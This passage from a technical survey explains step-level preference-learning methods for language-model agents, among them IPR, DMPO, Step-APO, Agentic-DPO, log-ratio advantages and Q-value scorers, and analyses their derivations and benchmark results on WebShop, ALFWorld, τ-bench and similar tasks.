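Later in 2024, some of the same researchers improved the labels in *Watch Every Step!* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024), which introduces iterative step-level process refinement (IPR). The agent again follows the expert's run and departs from it at step t. This time, five rollouts estimate the value of the expert's action and another five estimate the value of the agent's. The agent's action counts as a mistake only if its value is lower by more than a set threshold and the run that followed it also earned less than the expert's.

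The step-level loss in IPR compares everything the expert did from step t onward, as the preferred output, with everything the agent did from that step, as the rejected output. Both start from the same history, but the loss lowers the probability of later actions in the rejected run whether or not they were sensible. Xiong's group adds this loss to the trajectory-level loss of ETO and to an imitation loss.

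They tested IPR with Llama 2 on WebShop, ALFWorld and InterCodeSQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database. Step-PPO in the table is reinforcement learning with the same kind of step rewards. The figures are average rewards times 100:

| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
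| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

IPR scored highest on every benchmark, though its ALFWorld margins over ETO amount to only two or three tasks. The paper's headline gain of 5.8% on WebShop is relative; the absolute difference is 3.9 points. The scores for ETO and IPR come from each method's best round, which inflates both. On WebShop, IPR scored below 64 in its first two rounds, overtook ETO in the third, peaked in the fourth and then declined.

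Removing one loss at a time gives better evidence of what the step-level loss contributes. Without it, IPR's WebShop reward fell from 71.3 to 66.4, while removing the trajectory-level loss lowered it only to 70.2. Removing the imitation loss reduced reward the most, to 61.8 on WebShop and from 61.3 to 31.7 on InterCodeSQL. A database query has far more wrong versions than right ones, so making one wrong version less likely does little to make the right one likely.

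The labels were decent. On WebShop, up to 82% of the pairs agreed with a hand-written rule for scoring pages, but training took three times as long as with ETO. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the rollouts with a trained reward model, the WebShop reward was 68.9, between those of ETO and full IPR.

### When the normalising term does not cancel

ETO treats a whole run as one output, so its normalising term depends only on the instruction. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, object that an agent chooses its actions one at a time. If the KL penalty applies to each choice, each step has its own normalising term Z(hₜ). Two runs have different histories after their first different action, so their terms differ and needn't cancel when the runs are compared.

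DMPO instead penalises differences between the *occupancy measures* of the trained model and the reference model. An agent's occupancy measure is the distribution of the situations it gets into and the actions it takes there, with later steps weighted less by a discount factor γ. With this penalty, a single normalising term Z applies to all situations. But a run of T steps contains 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) copies of β log Z, so a long run has more of them than a short one. Dividing each run's total by this sum leaves one copy per run, and these cancel when two runs are compared.

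The resulting loss looks like the trajectory-level loss with a weight on each step. Counting the steps from t = 0, the weight is

φ(t, T) = γᵗ (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

In a five-step run with γ = 0.5, DMPO's weights are 1, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. Even with γ close to 1, they fall steadily from 1 to 0.2. The weights depend only on a step's position, so they don't reflect which steps mattered. Forgetting to choose a colour just before buying would get little weight, however serious the mistake.

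The original problem matters when the environment responds partly at random or when rewards are discounted. If each action has only one possible result and late rewards count in full, β log Z(hₜ) at the optimum is the best value attainable from hₜ, after subtracting the KL penalty. Each step's log-ratio score is then the change in this value, plus any reward. When the scores are added up over a run, the intermediate values cancel as they did for the advantages, leaving the final reward minus the value at the start. Both runs start from the same instruction, so the trajectory-level loss is exact, even if one run is longer. WebShop meets these conditions when rewards are undiscounted. Shi and colleagues describe DMPO as a good approximation, since an agent can't always achieve the occupancy measure that the formula requires.

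In practice DMPO helped somewhat. In one experiment, where the rejected runs were full of repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat ordinary DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.5 points, and lost the other two, by 0.3 and 4.1 points. With cleaner runs and Llama 2, it scored 70.1 to ETO's 69.8 on WebShop and 72.4 to ETO's 68.5 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. DMPO also had γ to tune, which DPO lacks. The clearest difference was that DPO's performance on ScienceWorld fell quickly as the noisy rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's held steady. Shi and colleagues found that small values of γ worked best with noisy runs and larger ones with clean runs, which makes sense if the later steps of a noisy run are mostly meaningless.

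### Adding value estimates to the loss

Ordinary step-level DPO treats a narrow preference and a wide one alike. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CPL*, put the size of the difference into the loss. Their method is called step-level advantage preference optimisation (Step-APO). Let m be the preferred action's lead in log-ratio score, and let V⁺ and V⁻ be the tree-search values of the positions that the two actions lead to. The loss is

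L = −log σ( m − (V⁺ − V⁻) )

and the strength of each update is proportional to σ((V⁺ − V⁻) − m). At the start of training, when m is zero, a pair with equal values gets a weight of 0.5 and a pair with a value gap of 0.7 gets 0.67. Once the preferred action leads by 2, the weights are 0.12 and 0.21. Pairs with a large gap thus keep their influence for longer.

Step-APO's derivation is weak because it applies the Bradley-Terry model to the immediate reward of each step, but in this search only the final answer earns a reward. Taken literally, the model would give any two intermediate steps an equal chance of being preferred, whereas the training pairs rank them by value. It's safer to treat Step-APO as DPO with a margin that grows with the value gap, and to judge it by its results.

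Those results come from mathematics and other reasoning tasks, not from agents. The model first writes a plan step by step and then a solution. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from GSM8K and MATH, and also tested it on programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The figures are percentages correct:

| Training after imitation | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA |
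|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 63.8 | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| DPO on whole answers | 37.7 | 69.3 | 43.9 | 24.2 |
| DPO on steps | 37.9 | 69.8 | 42.7 | 25.3 |
| Step-APO | 40.6 | 71.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |

Applying preference learning to steps instead of whole answers made almost no difference by itself. Adding the values improved results, most convincingly on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems. The gains over step-level DPO were 10 questions on HumanEval and 12 on GPQA.

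### Choosing the pairs

A tree search produces several candidate actions at each step, and one way to form a preference pair is to match the best with the worst. The labels are rarely wrong because the two actions differ so much in quality. But the worst action may be one the agent rarely takes, so learning to avoid it may not help with harder choices. For instance, training a shopping agent not to click aimlessly between pages doesn't help it choose between two plausible pairs of sandals.

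Wang and colleagues found that using only the best and worst plan steps at each point improved on imitation, and that pairing every step of positive value with every step of negative value improved performance further. The broader pairing also produced more training pairs, so variety may not fully explain the further gain. But doing the same with the written-out solutions lowered performance, so more data wasn't always better.

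In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, which deals with long mathematical and scientific reasoning, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) keep only pairs with a clear gap. They estimate the chance of a correct final answer after each candidate step and keep a pair only if the logarithms of the two chances differ by more than 0.4, meaning one chance is more than about 1.5 times the other. Queries A and B, at 0.6 and 0.2, would pass, but 0.6 and 0.5 would not. Chances of 0.02 and 0.01 would also pass, so on very hard problems the filter depends on small probabilities that are difficult to estimate. Xiong et al. draw new pairs in each round and make the latest model the new reference, so the pairs reflect the model's current behaviour.

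IPR pairs an expert's action with the agent's own mistake, so each pair corrects an error the agent already tends to make. But all these comparisons occur at points along the expert's runs, which the agent may rarely reach on its own. The expert may also write differently from the agent, in which case the agent learns the expert's style along with the decision.

### Why the length of an action matters

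A language model writes an action token by token, so the log-probability of the action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio is therefore also a sum over tokens. Suppose training adds 0.05 to the log-probability of every token in a preferred action. A 20-token action gains 1 in total, and a 200-token action gains 10, even if both express equally good decisions.

Long actions contribute more token gradients to each update, so pairs containing them tend to dominate a batch early in training. Their scores also grow faster, so the sigmoid soon saturates, which shrinks their gradients. When the rejected action is much longer than the preferred one, the model can reduce the loss by making each token in the rejected action slightly less likely, and it may learn a general preference for brevity. This problem is especially relevant to agents because one action may be just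 a click and the next a click after a paragraph of reasoning.

Dividing each action's log-ratio by its own length would remove the effect, but the derivation needs the two copies of β log Z(h) to cancel, and they would not if their divisors differed. Dividing both log-ratios by the same number avoids this problem.

### Expert actions against the student's likely mistakes

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, use such a shared divisor in a method that needs neither rollouts nor rewards. They start with a set of expert runs and train a model, the *student*, to imitate them. A frozen copy of this student becomes the reference model. Training then proceeds in five rounds, each with new rejected actions:

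1. At each selected point in an expert run, the current student proposes four possible next actions. The environment doesn't execute any of them.
2. A program discards proposals that it can't parse and those that amount to the expert's action, such as the same tool with the same arguments in a different order.
3. The most probable of the remaining proposals becomes the rejected action, and the expert's action is the preferred one. If no proposals remain, the method skips this point for the round.
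4. The student trains on these pairs with the step-level loss, plus an imitation loss with a weight of 0.5.

The coefficient in the step-level loss depends on the longer of the two actions:

β_eff = β / √(number of tokens in the longer action)

with β = 0.008. The square root is a compromise between summing over tokens and averaging over them. In the example above, the 200-token action's score would now be about three times that of the 20-token action instead of ten times. Because β_eff varies from pair to pair, the loss no longer corresponds to a single KL-penalised objective, but within each pair the normalising term still cancels.

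To separate decisions from their wording, Chen and Yuille also train the student on the same action in several formats. For example, they may rename the tool "find_user_id_by_name_zip" to "lookup_customer_by_name_zip" in both the instructions and the two actions. They also add a mistake and its correction to some histories, so that the student is trained to continue after an error.

The method largely avoids credit assignment by assuming that every expert action is good and every different action is worse. If the expert searched for "black sandals" and the student proposes "black anti-slip sandals", the student's query becomes the rejected action even if it would have found the product sooner. This problem matters less for tasks with one correct tool call than for open-ended searching.

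Chen and Yuille tested the method on StableToolBench (calling software tools), the retail part of τ-bench (helping a simulated customer over many turns) and Mind2Web (choosing the next action in recorded web tasks). The table gives their results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, in percent. DFT is a modified imitation loss:

| Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
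| Imitation | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Imitation with varied formats | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| DFT | 93.0 | 33.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

On StableToolBench, nearly all of the improvement over imitation came from the varied formats, and the preference pairs added only two points. On τ-bench, the formats added two points and the pairs added almost 18. DFT reached 33.0 without any rejected actions, so part of that gain may not depend on them. ETO's τ-bench result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three seeds.

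Agentic-DPO and GRPO scored too closely on τ-bench to tell which is better, given standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.5 points. But each training step took 13.6 times as long with GRPO as with imitation, and only 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO. The 1.6 figure may leave out the time for generating the student's proposals, since the explanation for it mentions only the scoring of the two actions. The GRPO baseline was also modest. On StableToolBench it used groups of four runs, and in many groups all four had the same result, so GRPO could learn nothing from them.

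The imitation loss is important here too. With a 2-billion-parameter model, removing it during preference training lowered accuracy on StableToolBench from 90.9% to 72.5%. Skipping the initial imitation stage lowered accuracy to zero, because the student never produced an action that the program could parse. Drawing more than two to four proposals at each point helped little.

It's somewhat puzzling that the preference pairs help as much as they do. Chen and Yuille prove, for a simplified model, that the preference and imitation gradients initially point in the same direction if the rejected actions are random draws from the reference model. The preference gradient is then β/2 times the imitation gradient. With β = 0.008 and an imitation weight of 0.5, it is 125 times weaker than the weighted imitation gradient, even before the division by length. Using the most likely mistake as the rejected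 action changes the preference gradient's direction, and the imitation gradient shrinks as the student gets better at copying the expert. Both effects could make the pairs matter more than this calculation suggests, but the experiments don't isolate either one.

The student never acts in the environment during training, so it gets no practice in situations that arise only from its own earlier choices. The added mistakes help a little. Without them, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on altered versions of the StableToolBench tasks fell from 85.5% to 78.5%. But these mistakes are calls to tools from the task's own list, not errors that the student made, and the expert's next action remains correct after each of them. If the student buys the wrong product or cancels the wrong order, it may need a course of action that no expert run contains.

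## Why can a difference of log-probabilities measure how good an action is?

The loss that step-level DPO uses to train an agent contains a score for each action, β log [π_θ(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)]. If this score measures how good the action is, we can use the trained model and its reference model to evaluate any action, including one that another model proposed. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that under ideal conditions the score equals the advantage, Q − V. It therefore correctly ranks the actions available at one point, but it doesn't give the chance of completing the task.

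### One decision per token

The original derivation of DPO treats a complete response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues instead treat each token as an action. The state s is all the text so far. Choosing token a appends it to that text to give the next state s′, so the transition is deterministic. Any token can have a reward r(s, a), though usually only the last one does, and the KL penalty applies at every token.

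We start with the last token. No tokens follow it, so the earlier result for single responses applies. The best policy's average reward minus its penalty is V(s) = β log Z(s), where Z(s) is the normalising term.

Now go back one token. Choosing a earns r(s, a) and leads to s′, from which the policy can still collect V(s′). The token is therefore worth

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

where V is zero once the response has ended. This is the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a choice through the value of the state it leads to. The policy now faces the same problem as at the last token, with Q in place of r, so

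V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), summed over all tokens a

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Repeating this back to the first token gives Q, V and the best policy π* for the whole response. (Rafailov and colleagues include β log π_ref(a | s) in their Q. Leaving it out, as here, doesn't change π*.) Q and V are *soft* values, which means they assume the agent afterwards follows the best policy under the penalty, not its current policy, and they subtract future penalties.

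Taking logarithms of the last formula gives the central result:

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

By the Bellman equation, the right-hand side is also r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). Over a response that starts in state s₀ and earns a total reward R, the intermediate values cancel, as they did for the steps of a run:

sum of the log-ratio scores = R − V(s₀)

Two responses to the same prompt have the same V(s₀), so the difference between their summed scores is the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss.

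The same cancellation happens among the tokens of an agent's action, so the sum of their scores, but not the average, equals Q(h, a) − V(h) for the whole action.

### The two search queries with β = 0.1

Suppose that the choice between queries A and B is the last one the agent makes, so Q is simply the chance of success. Halving the β of the earlier example gives these figures:

| | Query A | Query B |
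|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the best policy | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Log-ratio score | +0.0675 | −0.3325 |

The scores again differ by 0.4, the same as the difference between the Q-values. The baseline is V = 0.1 × log(0.5e⁶ + 0.5e²) = 0.5325, and adding it to each score recovers the Q-values, 0.6 and 0.2.

This baseline, V, is 0.060 lower than the average Q of the best policy, which is 0.982 × 0.6 + 0.018 × 0.2 = 0.593, because V subtracts the penalty for departing from the reference model. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) point out the same difference in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* for a closely related objective that rewards randomness in the policy.

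The baseline also depends on the reference model. If that model already picked query A nine times out of ten, the scores would be +0.010 and −0.390. Query A would be as good as before, but its score would be close to zero because training could raise its probability only slightly.

A score of zero also doesn't separate good actions from bad ones. When actions are drawn from the reference model, the average score is −β times a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. In the table, this average is −0.1325. Rafailov and colleagues use this property to explain why preferred responses often become less probable during DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, so the average score of those responses has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference model.

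An action's chance of success can't be calculated from its score without V. The scores in the table would be the same if the queries succeeded with probabilities 1.0 and 0.6, or 0.4 and 0. An agent can still use the scores to compare actions at the same point, because V is the same for all of them. But when two actions are at different points, the one with the higher score may well have the lower chance of success.

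### Every model is optimal for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is the best policy for some reward. If the reward is the log-ratio score of any model against any reference model, the formula for V gives zero everywhere, and the best policy is that first model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, had already proved a similar result for policies in general.

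The result guarantees that the scores are consistent with each other, but not that they fit the actual task. That depends on the labels and on how well training generalises from them. If someone swapped all the labels in the training data, the scores would still be advantages, but for a reward that favours bad actions.

The direct evidence in *From r to Q* is encouraging but thin. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts, then altered a few words in correct summaries. In one case, they changed a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job to a $250,000 offer for a management job. The token scores identified both errors and changed little elsewhere, although no training label had marked individual words. The paper shows only a handful of such cases and doesn't report how often the scores identify the error.

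A search experiment tests the idea less directly. If the scores contain future value, searching for the most probable summary under the trained model should also find better summaries. When the search kept five partial summaries at a time instead of one, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one rose by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and their quality fell, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned scores.

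### Different step rewards, the same best policy

An outcome reward is zero until the task ends, while log-ratio scores assign a number to every step. Both can nevertheless lead to the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained when this happens. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

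r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the potentials at the start and the end. If the potential is zero at the end, every run from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Adding rewards this way is called *potential-based reward shaping*. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task. For instance, an agent that received 0.1 for every product page it opened could keep collecting reward by repeatedly opening a page and going back. With a potential, going back subtracts exactly what opening the page added.

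Here are three ways to reward the same successful shopping run:

| Reward | Search | Open the product | Buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Φ = 0.5 while the right product is open, otherwise 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Φ = V, with values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 before the three steps | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.5 |

Preferences between complete runs from the same start can't distinguish these rewards, because each reward shifts the totals of all those runs by the same amount. The log-ratio score corresponds to the last row, where the potential is V.

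When V is the potential, the agent doesn't need to plan ahead, because the action with the highest immediate score also has the highest Q. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends choosing the action with the highest advantage directly. Running reinforcement learning with the advantage as the reward gives the same best policies if the advantages are exact, but it wastes computation. When the advantages are estimated, errors can make the scores around a loop of actions add up to more than zero, and an agent that maximises the total score can then get stuck in that loop. Several training methods still use log-ratio scores as rewards, including iStar, which assigns them to single steps.

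### Win-or-lose labels teach the order, not the size

The gap of 0.4 in the example comes from the formula for the best policy. Real training uses only labels, which DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model produced. Under that model, a gap of 0.4 means that query A wins about 60% of its comparisons with query B. Given enough such labels, the scores would converge to a gap of 0.4.

A tree search instead produces one pair with one fixed label, "A is better than B". The loss on this pair keeps falling as A's score moves further above B's, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.4 to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that the DPO loss is lowest when the gap is infinite, if every pair has a fixed winner and the model can set each response's probability freely. This holds for any β, so a stricter KL penalty doesn't help.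 *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the argument to mathematics, where one answer is right and the other wrong. Correct and incorrect solutions share many tokens, so driving an incorrect solution's probability to zero can damage the model more generally.

In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. Its size then depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the length of the actions, as well as on the difference in Q. Chances of success of 0.6 and 0.5 produce the same label as 0.6 and 0.2. A gap of 3 can't be a difference between two chances of success, because that difference never exceeds 1.

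Labels that vary do contain some information about the size of the gap in Q. Suppose that five rollouts after each query decide the label, ties don't count, and training uses many fresh labels for the same choice. The two queries' scores would then settle 3.0 apart if their chances of success were 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.66 apart if they were 0.6 and 0.5. The better query scores higher in both cases, and the wider gap in Q produces the wider gap in scores, but the gap in scores measures how reliably the labels agree rather than the gap in Q.

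We only need scores to be in the right order to choose the best of several candidates. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that, for reward models in general, any transformation that keeps the order of the rewards also keeps the choice. But to add up scores over several steps, we also need their sizes to be right. If a run has one bad step and two mildly good ones, its total could be positive or negative depending on how much training stretched each log-probability difference.

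Even the order of actions is reliable only for those that the labels compare, directly or through other pairs. Hejna and colleagues note that a policy can minimize their preference loss while putting high probability on actions outside the data. If an agent proposes such an action, the action may score highly without any evidence that it works.

### When the environment responds at random

Adding a token to a text always gives the same result, but an agent also has to deal with customers, search engines and other programs, whose responses can vary. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, examine what remains of the theory in this case. The Bellman equation now needs an average over the possible next states:

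Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V(s′)

The formula for the best policy doesn't change, because the agent has to choose before it knows the response. The log-ratio score is therefore still exactly Q − V.

What changes is the sum over a run. V at the state the agent actually reaches may be higher or lower than the average that went into Q, so the values no longer cancel completely:

sum of the log-ratio scores = R − V(s₀) − luck

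Luck here is the total amount by which the values of the states a run reaches exceed their averages. In the two-query example, a run that picks A scores +0.0675 whether it then succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). The score still measures the quality of the decision, but the scores in a run no longer add up to its reward, even after allowing for shaping.

Knox and colleagues draw the same distinction for human preferences. Someone may prefer the run with the better outcome or the run with the better decisions. The two standards agree if the result of each action is certain and both runs start in the same state and continue to the end. Otherwise they can disagree, as when an agent does everything right but the product is out of stock.

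When DPO trains on whole runs, it adjusts the summed scores to match which run did better, so the actions get credit for some of the luck in the outcome. Step-level pairs based on averaged rollouts largely avoid this problem because they compare estimates of Q after the same history.

There is also a subtler mismatch, because rollouts measure Q for the agent that performs them, whereas the theory concerns Q under the best policy. Cho and colleagues give an example in which a weak policy earns more from one state and the best policy earns more from another. If the training data mix runs from both policies without labelling which is which, the contradiction looks like randomness in the environment, and the learner may rank the wrong state higher. They suggest recording which policy produced each run and accounting for it in the loss. They tested this on simulated robot control, not on language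 models.

### Scores from models that already exist

Oh and colleagues also apply the theory without any new training. Developers often publish both a base model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning. If the further-trained model is the best policy under a KL penalty, with the base model as its reference, then the log-ratio of their probabilities is an advantage. The researchers call it *progress advantage*. Computing it takes one pass through each model over a completed run, with no labels and no further rollouts.

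Subtracting the reference model's log-probability can keep a correct action from scoring low just because its text is improbable. In an example from airline customer service, an agent correctly looked up a reservation and refused to cancel it. The finished model gave the text of the correct tool calls low probability, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary sentences. The base model, which serves as the reference, gave them even lower probability, so subtracting its log-probability left positive scores.

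The assumption that the finished model is optimal is strong, and Oh and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly test it for public models because they don't know how the developers trained them. Even if the assumption held, the scores would be advantages for whatever reward the developers used, which may have little to do with tasks like buying sandals or cancelling flights. The base model is also an imperfect reference in most of the pairs. Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples before reinforcement learning, so the log-ratio includes changes in style and format from that stage. Among the main models in the study, only Olmo 3 came with the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning.

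Many recent training methods have no explicit KL penalty and instead clip each update to limit how far the probabilities can move. Oh and colleagues argue that the theory also covers these methods, because the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2 if every probability stays within a fraction ε of the reference model's. But clipping normally limits the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of runs, so a model can still drift far from the reference model over many batches. A small KL divergence also doesn't imply that the probabilities follow the exponential formula that the identity depends on.

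### Choosing one of eight runs

The first experiment used the scores to choose among eight complete attempts at each task. It covered WebShop (100 tasks), the airline part of τ²-bench, where the agent helps a simulated customer (50), the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard or BFCL, which tests sequences of tool calls (200), and AgentDojo, with simulated email, Slack, banking and travel tools (97). ThinkPRM-14B is a process reward model trained on mathematical reasoning. In each cell, the first success rate is for Gemma 4 with 4 billion parameters and the second for Qwen3.5 with 9 billion, in percent:

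| How to choose the run | WebShop | Airline | BFCL | AgentDojo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run without random sampling | 32.0 / 21.0 | 34.0 / 60.0 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 48.5 / 94.8 | 33.4 / 54.6 |
| Random choice among eight | 41.6 / 26.4 | 34.5 / 64.8 | 17.5 / 38.5 | 38.8 / 89.0 | 33.1 / 54.7 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 43.0 / 33.0 | 28.0 / 58.0 | 19.0 / 40.0 | 44.3 / 88.7 | 33.6 / 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 45.0 / 42.0 | 48.0 / 72.0 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 43.3 / 91.8 | 38.8 / 62.1 |
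| Perfect choice | 53.0 / 49.0 | 58.0 / 78.0 | 22.0 / 48.0 | 48.5 / 94.8 | 45.4 / 67.5 |

On average, progress advantage closed about half the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. All of its improvement over a single run without random sampling came from WebShop and the airline tasks. It matched the single run on BFCL and did worse on AgentDojo.

In a separate WebShop test with Qwen2.5-7B, progress advantage reached 35%, compared with 33% for the researchers' own version of AgentPRM and 31% for a random choice. Training the agent on WebShop with GRPO and using the model from before that training as the reference raised the figure to 38%. The test had 100 tasks, so these differences amount to only a few purchases.

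The figures for progress advantage are optimistic, because Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining the token scores separately for each setting. They tried 25 pairs of rules, with one rule for combining token scores within a step and one for combining step scores across a run. The rules included taking the mean, the minimum or the last value. The theory doesn't justify these alternatives, because in it a step's advantage is the sum of its token scores. The minimum is particularly odd because the formula subtracts the reference model's lowest log-probability from the trained model's lowest, and these may belong to different tokens.

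With one fixed combination for all settings, the method's average rank among eight ways of choosing a run worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, which was still the best. This test isn't fully independent either, since the researchers picked that combination for its average rank in the same experiments. The paper also describes the combination inconsistently, as the mean over tokens and maximum over steps in one place and as the last value for both in another.

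### A test with the true reference model

These benchmarks hardly test the claim about random environments. WebShop always responds the same way to the same action, and the simulated airline customer ran without random sampling, so the differences between runs came from the agent. A smaller experiment with two puzzle games is more informative. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each game themselves, so they knew the true reference model, and then used progress advantage to choose one of 128 runs for each of 64 starting positions.

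In Sokoban, a box-pushing game with deterministic moves, using the true reference model led to a successful run every time. Using the base model, a less accurate reference, improved on random choice by just 4.1 points. Averaging the weights of the base and finished models to approximate the true reference recovered about 60% of the difference. The right reference model can therefore matter a great deal, and users of public models usually don't have it.

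In FrozenLake, the player crosses a frozen lake, and each intended move succeeds with probability 0.8. All three reference models gave similar improvements over random choice, but a large gap to perfect choice remained. The theory predicts such a gap because the advantage leaves out luck. A sensible move gets the same score whether the player slips into a hole or stays on the ice. Choosing the run that succeeded therefore also requires looking at how each run ended.

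### Predicting failure and finding the faulty step

The same scores can predict whether a finished run succeeded. Oh and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models, progress advantage reached 0.72 to 0.87 on the airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the runs from their text, reached 0.52 to 0.73 on the airline tasks but 0.85 to 0.90 on the retail runs of three of the four models.

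The airline figures are very uncertain because there were only 50 runs per model. For Qwen3-14B, which succeeded on six of them, the 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.96, and the researchers don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general. Progress advantage again used the best combination for each setting. With a fixed combination, its average rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, behind Sonnet's 2.00 but ahead of the other six methods.

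A fairer comparison used the best of the same 25 combinations for each model's log-probabilities. The best AUROCs averaged 0.73 for the log-ratio, 0.68 for the finished model alone and 0.70 for the base model alone. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability therefore helps, but either model's probabilities alone provide much of the predictive power.

The scoring models can evaluate other models' runs. The Gemma pair predicted which airline runs by two Qwen models succeeded, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

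Finding the step where a run went wrong tests credit assignment more directly, and in theory the advantage is clearly better suited to this than Q. After a fatal mistake, Q stays low for every later action, however sensible. The advantage should be low at the mistake and then recover, because it compares each action with what was still possible. Oh and colleagues therefore picked the step with the lowest score in each of 184 failed runs by teams of GPT-4o agents. The runs came from *Who & When*, a benchmark in which annotators marked the decisive error. The task was hard for all the methods, but on the part with a hand-crafted agent team, progress advantage came close to AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find such errors.

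## How much does a Q-value model help an agent choose its next action?

An agent can also use step scores before it acts. It writes several candidate actions, a scoring model rates them, and the agent executes only the highest-rated one, so it has no rejected actions to undo. Zhai and colleagues built such a system for WebShop and HotPotQA. Later work has tried the idea on harder tasks, such as repairing software, sometimes using an ordinary language model to score the candidates.

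### A small scorer for several agents

Zhai and colleagues kept the scorer separate from the agent. The scorer is Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which they trained with the step-level DPO loss on pairs from their tree search. The agent that produced those pairs was Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters. At each step of a new task, the agent samples five candidate actions, and the scorer gives each candidate the score

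score(h, a) = β log π_θ(a | h) − β log π_ref(a | h)

where π_θ is the trained Phi-1.5, π_ref is the copy from before preference training, and β is 0.1. The agent then executes the candidate with the highest score. The comparison is legitimate because all five candidates follow the same history.

Both terms of the formula must refer to the same candidate. The printed equation uses the preferred action in the first term and the rejected action in the second, which makes no sense for a new candidate because it isn't part of a preference pair. This misprint appears in both Zhai and colleagues' preprint and the AAAI 2025 version, and the preprint also omits the second logarithm.

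The Q-value model uses only the text of the history and the candidate actions, so it also works with agents whose weights are not public, such as GPT-4-turbo.

### Results with 2024 models

The tests used 100 tasks from each benchmark and language models that are now old. The same Phi-1.5 scorer for each benchmark, trained only on Phi-3-mini's data, served all four agents. The figures are average rewards:

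| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with scorer | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Phi-3-mini's gain on WebShop is far too large to be chance, but GPT-4-turbo's gains could be. On HotPotQA, GPT-4-turbo answered 44 questions correctly alone and 50 with the Q-value model. The standard error of that difference is about 7 questions if the two results are independent. It is probably somewhat smaller, because both runs used the same questions. Agents did better with the Q-value model in all eight comparisons, which is some evidence that it helps, but the comparisons aren't independent because they share two sets of tasks and two Q-value models.

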